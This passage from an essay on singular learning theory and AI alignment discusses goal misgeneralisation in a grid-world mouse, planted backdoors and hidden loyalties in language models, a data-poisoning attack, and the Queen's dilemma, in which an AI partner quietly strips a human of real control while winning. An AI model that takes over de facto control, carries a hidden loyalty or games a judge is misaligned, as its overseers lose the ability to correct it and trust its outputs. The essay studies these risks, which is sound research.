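½ · ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = E_x[ g_i(x) · g_j(x) ]

where w_i is the probability of misreading *i*, E_x is an average over inputs, and H is a polynomial that stays within constant multiples of the excess loss. Two misreadings that cause errors on the same inputs are therefore linked in the geometry, while two that never affect the same input are not.

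Murfet and Troiani work this out for a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 add nothing to the curvature. Three of the other six matter only on the string BA, so changes to one can offset changes to another. This makes two more directions flat and leaves four curved. One of the four corresponds to the rule that keeps the machine in its "accept" state, and misreading that rule causes errors on every string that begins with A.

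The geometry therefore reflects the program, at least in a case where the program was known in advance. Nobody could infer from four curved directions alone that the machine looks for an A. The geometry also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani point out that one with a built-in shortcut for part of a program would hide that part's structure. They also note that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare the geometry with, and they offer the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis.

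If the hypothesis is right, an objective that a network represents and uses should affect the posterior, because the objective is part of the algorithm. A disposition is less likely to have a recognisable signature, since very different algorithms can produce the same disposition.

### How far the known structures are from goals

The induction circuit continues repeated sequences whether or not this is useful, and an agent could use it in pursuit of almost any goal. The 510 token clusters that Gordon and colleagues found are even less like goals, since they show only which inputs a network treats alike.

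The two bracket-checking algorithms are closer to goals. Like a right and a wrong goal, they give the same answers on the training data but different answers elsewhere. However, the network only classifies one string at a time and never has to choose between different ways of reaching the same outcome, so the experiment could not distinguish a goal from a fixed rule.

Reward models may come closest to having a goal among their structures, because another system can use their scores to choose between answers. The reward model is then a represented objective, although it is outside the system that chooses. However, the patterning team reduced a reward model's tendency to score long answers higher without locating the structure responsible.

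Even for ordinary circuits, it is hard to infer what a circuit does from the geometry of the loss. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) used interventions to identify a bracket-matching circuit in the language model Pythia-1B. They then measured the curvature of the loss around each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) at 154 points in training. Changes in curvature tended to accompany changes in how much a component mattered to the task, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model.

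Ji and colleagues write that measurements from singular learning theory can't by themselves identify which computation a change in geometry reflects. They chose bracket matching because it has a known algorithm with exact intermediate values to check against. Researchers looking for an unintended goal would have no such values.

### The corner and the cheese

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues studied this in 2022, and their main suggestion was that it comes from a bias towards simple solutions. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues turn that suggestion into a calculation.

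Regret replaces the loss, and is defined as the best achievable average return minus the agent's own. After *n* episodes, the posterior is proportional to exp(−*n* · G_n(*w*)) · φ(*w*), where G_n(*w*) is the estimated regret of an agent with weights *w*. Agents with other weights produced the episodes, so the estimate reweights each one. If the agent that produced an episode had a probability of 0.1 of taking its actions, and the agent with weights *w* has a probability of 0.2, the episode counts double.

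Reweighting lets the theory cover agents whose own actions help produce their training data, but it can't supply information about places the old agents never visited.

The free-energy formula then has the same form as before, with regret in place of loss, so a simple policy with higher regret can be more probable than a complex policy with lower regret. The complex policy becomes more probable once *n* / ln *n* exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret. The proof covers optimal policies in deterministic environments, provided the network can represent one. The policies that matter most to the argument about alignment are only locally optimal, such as always going to the corner. For these, the formula needs an extra condition on the variance of the regret estimates, and researchers have to verify that condition case by case.

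Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a mouse on an open 11-by-11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The mouse received a reward of 1 for reaching it, reduced by 2% for each extra step. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly. Training typically passed through three stages:

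| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean LLC in 25 networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, collecting the cheese if it can do so on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret dropped suddenly between stages, and the LLC estimate rose sharply at the same time, as the theory predicts. If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have gone to the corner when it should have gone to the cheese. The researchers chose this setting because it most often produced both transitions. In some other settings the mouse skipped the corner-seeking stage.

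The formula also suggests why rare exceptions are a problem. The policies in the second and third stages differ in regret only in episodes where the cheese is placed randomly. Suppose the corner-seeking policy loses 0.5 on average in those episodes, and the LLCs stay at 126 and 329 whatever the mixture.

| Share of episodes with random cheese | Average extra regret of corner-seeking | Episodes before the posterior prefers cheese-seeking |
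|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 536,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 74 million |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

Real training could switch much earlier or later, since the formula leaves out smaller terms and describes a Bayesian learner.

Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to power-seeking. If acquiring resources helps in many environments, a general habit of doing so might be simpler than a separate policy for each environment, and the posterior might give it more weight despite its higher regret. They haven't tested this. The argument depends on showing that the habit is simpler for a network, a step also missing from the argument about shortcuts around human values.

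The experiment explains how training could select a wrong goal, but the LLC didn't identify the goal. Elliott and colleagues recognised each stage by calculating what the mouse would do in every position. The mouse could also have a goal in one sense of the word but not in another. On a grid without internal walls, it can reach the cheese by always stepping towards it, without comparing plans, so even the best policy may contain no represented objective.

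Late in the third stage, the LLC fell gradually although the policy barely changed. The estimate can therefore detect changes in a network that its behaviour doesn't show, which is encouraging for people who want to look inside networks.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a formal version of the dispositional view. An agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that its actions are what we would predict if it were optimising for that goal. Their measure compares this prediction with a random choice. If a mouse picks the better of two moves 90% of the time, its score is

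0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

A mouse that always picks the better move scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

If the cheese is always in the corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" predict the same moves, so they get the same score. Moving the cheese makes their predictions differ. But "reach the cheese" may still score the same as "reach the cheese today" or "reach anything yellow", and each new test leaves other possibilities that fit equally well.

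In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a particular model of an agent fits the system. They also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. A mouse that searches for something yellow may have nothing in its network about cheese, even if cheese is the only yellow thing it ever encounters.

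Examining a network's internals may not reveal its goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) develops a measure that uses a policy's internals, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learnt, but these did no better than chance.

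That experiment is weak evidence that goals can't be found in weights. The tasks were to sort points into categories, which is hardly a goal. Anyone could probably have identified a network's task by running it on examples of both tasks, so the information was in the weights even though those classifiers failed to detect it. Susceptibilities avoid part of the difficulty because they measure responses to data instead of comparing raw weights.

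The objection about different implementations still matters, because a pattern that marks a goal in one network may not mark it in another. But a designer only needs to rule out descriptions of the goal that would lead to harmful behaviour in situations the agent might face, not find the single correct one. Whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things matters only if it might encounter something else that is yellow.

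### A test with a planted goal

A convincing test would use networks whose goals the experimenter already knows. On the grid, she could train some networks with the cheese always in the corner and others with the cheese anywhere, then train both groups a little longer with the cheese in the corner and check that they behaved alike in those episodes. A colleague who didn't know which network was which would try to sort them by goal, using only susceptibilities measured in those episodes. They could then check his sorting by moving the cheese and seeing whether each network still went to it.

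The cheese has to stay in the corner while he takes the measurements, because otherwise he could watch where the mouse went and the susceptibilities would add nothing. The bracket experiment gives some reason to think he could succeed, because the two algorithms had different susceptibilities on strings that both classified correctly. But Wang and Murfet already had labelled networks of each kind. A harder version of the test would include a goal that the colleague had never seen.

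The experimenter could test whether susceptibilities give early warning by repeating the measurements while a network is still learning its goal. She would compare when the first clear signal appears with when the mouse first leaves its usual route to go to cheese placed elsewhere. Adding internal walls would help to distinguish a goal from a reflex. She should also test whether simpler measures, such as gradient similarity, can detect the goal under the same conditions.

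As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test like this with susceptibilities. Elliott and colleagues describe measuring susceptibilities in reinforcement learning as future work.

The closest work uses backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear when the input contains a trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which draws on singular learning theory for background, explains that researchers use backdoors as stand-ins for models that reason deceptively, which they can't readily obtain.

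A different method has already produced a kind of early warning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger involved Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts for anomalies, and the group containing the trigger reached the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of training the backdoor. By then the backdoor already existed but still often fired on the wrong prompts, so the signal came before the behaviour was reliable. A backdoor can be a simple reflex, so detecting one early doesn't show that the same method would detect a goal.

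*AuditBench* (2026) provides more suitable subjects. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, which the models don't disclose when asked. An AI investigator had the most success with black-box tools, which examine only a model's answers, although tools that examine its internals sometimes helped. Susceptibilities would have to outperform the black-box tools to be worth using. The models with secret loyalties would be a particularly good test, because a loyalty could influence answers to many kinds of request without any single trigger.

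## Whether steering generalisation settles which values to aim at

If the test with planted goals succeeded and researchers could read a network's goal from its susceptibilities, patterning might let them change that goal. They would still have to decide what to change it to, because the patterning equation takes the target as an input and returns data for it whether the target is good or bad.

The equation is linear, so reversing the target reverses every change in the training weights. Wang and colleagues wanted their reward model to rely less on style, and their calculation gave an average weight of 0.27 to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal. With the opposite target, (−2, 1, 2), those pairs would have an average weight of 1.73, and the weights would be chosen to make the model rely more on style.

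*Infusion* (Rosser et al., 2026), which Wang and colleagues cite as related work, presents a similar calculation as a data-poisoning attack. It uses influence functions to find edits to a small share of the training documents that would produce a chosen behaviour after retraining.

The objection is that the programme could be right about how training data shapes behaviour and still leave open which behaviour anyone should want.

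### What the researchers concede

The researchers accept most of this. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues open their position paper with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. They study how a machine acquires a purpose and set aside the question of whose purposes should guide it, though they call that question "not less important".

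Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their proposed uses of patterning in alignment depend on someone being able to specify which structures are desirable. They suggest this may be easier than specifying good behaviour through training data alone, but they have not tested this. Resolution's founders write that singular learning theory might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene in training) but not their settings (what the behaviour should be).

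A designer therefore still has to choose a target, state it in a form the equation can use, and check afterwards whether the network reached it. In the reward-model experiment, the researchers chose to make style count for less. Some people would still want it to count for something, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more. The researchers stated their choice as three numbers, which turned out to favour refusals. They then checked the result mainly on RM-Bench, the same benchmark whose losses they had used to define the target.

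Even their more detailed target, with fifteen losses, conflicted with some useful training data. The magpie_ultra part of the data pairs a chosen answer from an instruction-tuned model with a rejected answer from a model without that tuning. These pairs were useful because they mostly lowered the losses on RM-Bench. But they lowered the Easy losses most, while the target was higher Easy losses and lower Hard ones.

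Suppose extra weight on such a pair changes the Easy loss by −3 and the Hard loss by −1. If we ignore correlations between the observables, the pair's score against a target of (1, 0, −1) is −3 + 1 = −2. Patterning therefore reduces the pair's weight, even though the pair improves the model on both splits. This happens because the researchers set a narrower gap between the two losses as the target, when they wanted a less biased model.

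### Can the choice of values wait?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the problem of getting values into a machine "value loading" and treated the choice of values as a separate problem. That separation suggests that engineers could develop a loading method now and society could pick the values later. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) calls this view the "simple thesis" and doubts it, because the methods developers use may affect which values they can give a system.

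His main example is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. This resembles act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It is less obvious how the same method could make an agent respect rights, which forbid treating a person in certain ways even when others would benefit.

A designer can put any target into patterning's equation, which seems to support the simple thesis. But the reward-model experiment used average losses as observables, and an average allows the kind of trade that rights forbid. If the loss on a 1,000-case benchmark falls by 0.1 on 990 cases and rises by 5 on the other ten, the average falls by 0.049, which is progress toward a target of lower average loss. Something similar happened to the patterned reward model, whose overall accuracy hardly changed while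 its accuracy on harmless requests that sound alarming fell by about 16 points. A designer can protect a group of cases by giving it its own observable, but she has to know beforehand which groups need protection.

The available data also limits the choice of target. Gabriel distinguishes between aligning a system with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) builds on his argument and points out that the data for these targets differs in cost and reliability. A developer can quickly collect thousands of judgments about which answer people prefer, but learning which answer was good for them might take years. Developers will be tempted to choose targets they already have data for.

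Gabriel's doubts therefore apply to patterning too, though less strongly than to a method that can only maximise one quantity. He also thinks the simple thesis contains a good design principle, that AI technology should be compatible with many different values. Patterning at least makes the target explicit, so people can argue about it.

The field has mostly put off choosing which values to aim at. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found less research on this choice than on technical methods, and little of the research on values had led to procedures developers could follow. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) warns that technical work without values to aim at would give us "a means for alignment, but no end".

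### Stating a target as a constraint

Wang and Murfet suggest that a designer could state constraints on the network's internal structure instead of describing good behaviour in full. Their example for honesty is that no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data, and for robustness, that the network's computations should not differ significantly between two given distributions.

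This is a reasonable reply, because people who disagree about how to live may still agree about some things an AI system should never do. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of alignment, which aims only for safe outcomes within some plausible scheme of human values, from a maximalist one, which aims for the best scheme for everyone. Constraints suit the minimalist aim and require much less agreement than the maximalist aim does.

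The honesty constraint is still hard to state. A component responds to deceptive text, in the sense that susceptibilities measure, if changing its weights affects how well the network predicts that text. A network with no such response might be bad at following a novel about a liar or recognising a scam. The designer wants a system that understands deception but doesn't practise it, so she needs examples that separate the two, such as conversations in which the system misleads a user. To collect them, she has to decide whether a white lie or a tactful omission counts as deception, which is a moral question.

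The calculation also gets harder. The response is −Cov(*A*, *B*), where *A* is the component's observable and *B* is the loss on deceptive text minus the average loss. To reduce it, the designer needs to know how the covariance itself changes when she shifts the data. If *A* and *B* stay fixed, the rate is

d Cov(*A*, *B*) / d*h* = −*n*β · ⟨(*A* − ⟨*A*⟩)(*B* − ⟨*B*⟩)(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩)⟩

This is an average of three deviations multiplied together, which is usually harder to estimate than a covariance from the same number of draws. Wang and Murfet don't work through this case, and neither of their main experiments had this kind of target. She would also have to constrain the response to individual examples, because strong responses in opposite directions can average to zero.

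The robustness constraint has a different weakness. A mouse that always runs to the corner does the same thing wherever the cheese is, so it could satisfy the constraint while pursuing the wrong goal.

A designer also could not rely on the network to obey a constraint exactly. Gabriel notes that perhaps the most promising technical approach to constraints requires developers to specify them fully in advance, and even then tends to satisfy them only approximately. Likewise, when no reweighting can reach the target in patterning, the pseudo-inverse returns the closest achievable result, which may still break the rule.

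### Getting the settings from scalable oversight

Resolution's founders hope that scalable oversight will help with the settings. In their plan, learning theory would identify the periods of training and the kinds of variation that matter most, and oversight methods would provide the training signal as models become more capable than their supervisors. With debate, for example, a designer could use the judge's verdicts as new preference pairs and the loss on those pairs as her observable.

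Oversight also needs help from learning theory. Debate might be safe if both debaters used the best possible strategy, but training may never reach that strategy. A debater could instead learn to sound confident, which is simple to do and wins often enough. According to internal model selection, a Bayesian learner may keep a simpler, less successful policy like this for a long time, so researchers might be able to detect it by measuring LLCs.

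Resolution wants to prove asymptotic guarantees for oversight methods, which would show that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution plans to assume some properties of the training process rather than prove them. Its launch post describes how the two approaches could work together but reports no experiment that combines them.

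Even if the combination works, the judge needs a standard. A debate could reveal a plan's hidden drawback, but the judge still has to decide how much it matters. If one judge cares more about liberty and another about safety, they might agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. Scalable oversight can therefore extend a person's judgment to cases she couldn't assess alone, but it doesn't determine whose judgment to extend.

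Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that most technical discussions concern one person and one agent, and argue that alignment with society also needs serious thought. In his earlier paper, Gabriel argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than identify the true ones. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise denies that alignment is merely a technical problem or a search for the "correct" values. If these papers are right, the designer needs a fair way for people to settle on a target, which learning theory cannot provide.

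Resolution's work on trust and legitimacy may be relevant here. Gillen lists both among the current projects of its agent foundations team, though he doesn't connect them with setting targets for patterning.

### The Queen's dilemma

Murfet has himself described a case in which a system does well at its task while people lose control of it. In *The Queen's Dilemma* (2024), he imagines a chess match in which an AI plays White, and a human and a second AI play Black together. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. Her AI partner makes all the other moves and can move any piece, including the queen. (The die represents the fact that AI systems act much faster than people do.)

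She tells her partner to put winning above everything else. If she plays much worse than her partner, it may arrange the pieces so that her queen can do little harm. She could still make any legal move when she rolls a six, but her moves would no longer matter much. Murfet describes this as keeping control de jure while losing it de facto.

One reader of the essay replied that the human evidently wants to play as well as win, so a perfectly aligned partner would accept some losses to give her a real part in the game. This is a good reply to Murfet's claim that even perfectly aligned systems might restrict human agency. Murfet acknowledges in a footnote that agency is itself a preference about how we achieve things as well as what we achieve.

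But including that preference in the target doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the human values a match at the probability of winning plus *v* times the share of Black's turns on which she has a meaningful choice. That share is one sixth if her queen is free and zero if it is boxed in. If boxing in the queen raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, she should want a free queen only if *v*/6 is more than 0.1, which means *v* is above 0.6. If the AI's advantage grows and boxing in the queen adds 30 points, *v* must be above 1.8 for her to want it free.

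Now suppose her true *v* is 2 but the designer sets it to 1.5. The mistake is harmless with the 10-point difference, but with the 30-point difference the partner boxes in her queen when she would rather keep it free. Any test that counts wins would record an improvement, and no move would look like disobedience.

The example shows that a designer can't target performance alone and expect human control to follow. She also needs an observable for control, such as how much the outcome depends on the human's choices, and has to decide how much weight to give it. People disagree about that weight. Another reader of the essay doubted that the best future is one where humans stay in charge indefinitely once AI systems are fully aligned.

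Murfet thinks oversight could make the underlying tension worse. If people approve only plans they can verify, they rule out some plans that would perform better, which creates pressure to work around their limits. This is plausible, but the essay offers no experiment, and the strength of this pressure in a trained system is unknown.

### Are human values already in the data?

Another reply is that a designer doesn't need to write values down, because a language model has already learnt a great deal about them from human writing. She only has to choose among the ways it could already generalise and train it towards the right one. The work on emergent misalignment gives this some support, because about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehaviour that training on insecure code had caused. If a network had learnt 1,000 kinds of character, all equally easy to bring out, picking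 one would take only about ten yes-or-no choices.

This would help with the old problem of specifying everything people value. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, imagined a machine that grants a wish to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building. The building explodes and throws her body clear. The wish didn't specify that she should be alive, and adding that condition would still leave out many other things that matter. Yudkowsky concluded that no short rule captures everything people care about, an idea usually called the complexity of value. A designer who can point to values a network has already learnt doesn't have to list them all.

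But complex values also allow the shortcuts that worry Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. A designer might aim for "a good person" and get a network that imitates someone its raters would consider good.

Gabriel considers several ways to avoid specifying moral principles, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. He objects that someone still has to decide which people the system should learn from, and whether to leave out those who behave unethically. People can also be mistaken about what is right, so a complete record of what they do and believe doesn't establish what an AI system should do.

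Patterning makes this decision unusually visible. Human writing includes both defences of slavery and arguments against it, and a designer who reweights the text is deciding how much each should influence the network. The data also contains the pattern behind the Queen's dilemma, that human decisions are worse than a future system's. That pattern may be accurate, but its accuracy would not settle whether the system should act on it.

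So this reply may make values much easier to state. It doesn't show that a designer can avoid choosing between them.

### Are values just ways of generalising?

A defender of the programme could go further and argue that values are only dispositions to behave in certain ways. On this view, a system that values honesty is one that would behave honestly across a wide range of situations. If a theory predicted its behaviour in all those situations, we would therefore know everything about its values.

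Even if that is true of the values a system has, it doesn't follow that we can use the theory to decide which values the system should have. In the bracket task, Nested and Equal-Count are both ways of generalising, and a complete theory would describe them equally well. Wang and Murfet could call Equal-Count unintended only because they already wanted a network that checks nesting.

The defender can answer that people's values are dispositions too. The right target would then be a fact about people, namely how their moral judgments would generalise with more information and time to think. This is a better argument, because a theory of generalisation might eventually apply to human brains as well as to artificial networks.

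But human judgments can be underspecified in the same way as training data. Someone who has always condemned lying may never have had to choose between telling the truth and protecting a friend. "Never lie" and "never lie unless it protects someone" would then both fit everything she has said. Her brain may be disposed towards the simpler rule, but she could reasonably ask whether it is the right one.

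More thinking might settle the matter for her, but the result could depend on which arguments she heard first and who presented them. The defender would need to say which influences count as reflection and which as manipulation, and that distinction already involves a judgment about values. Dispositions also include mistakes. Someone who reliably adds long columns of figures wrongly is disposed to give the wrong total, and her disposition doesn't make that total right.

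### Knowing that the target was reached

A theory of generalisation could help more with checking whether training has worked. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) compares alignment with principal-agent problems, in which one party acts on behalf of another. It argues that the real cause of a value-alignment problem is asymmetric information. An employer, for example, may see an employee's results but not how he achieved them. A designer can likewise observe a network's answers without knowing which mechanism produced them.

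Internal measurements could reduce that asymmetry. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet used them to find that one intervention had improved behaviour for a different reason than they had expected. But they acknowledge that the connection between their observables and safety still needs study, so a designer who reached her internal target exactly might still have an unsafe system.

She also shouldn't use the same measurements, whether benchmark losses or susceptibilities, to steer the network and to check it. It would be better to choose the data using some observables, hold others back until after retraining, and compare both sets with the network's behaviour in situations that weren't used to set the target.
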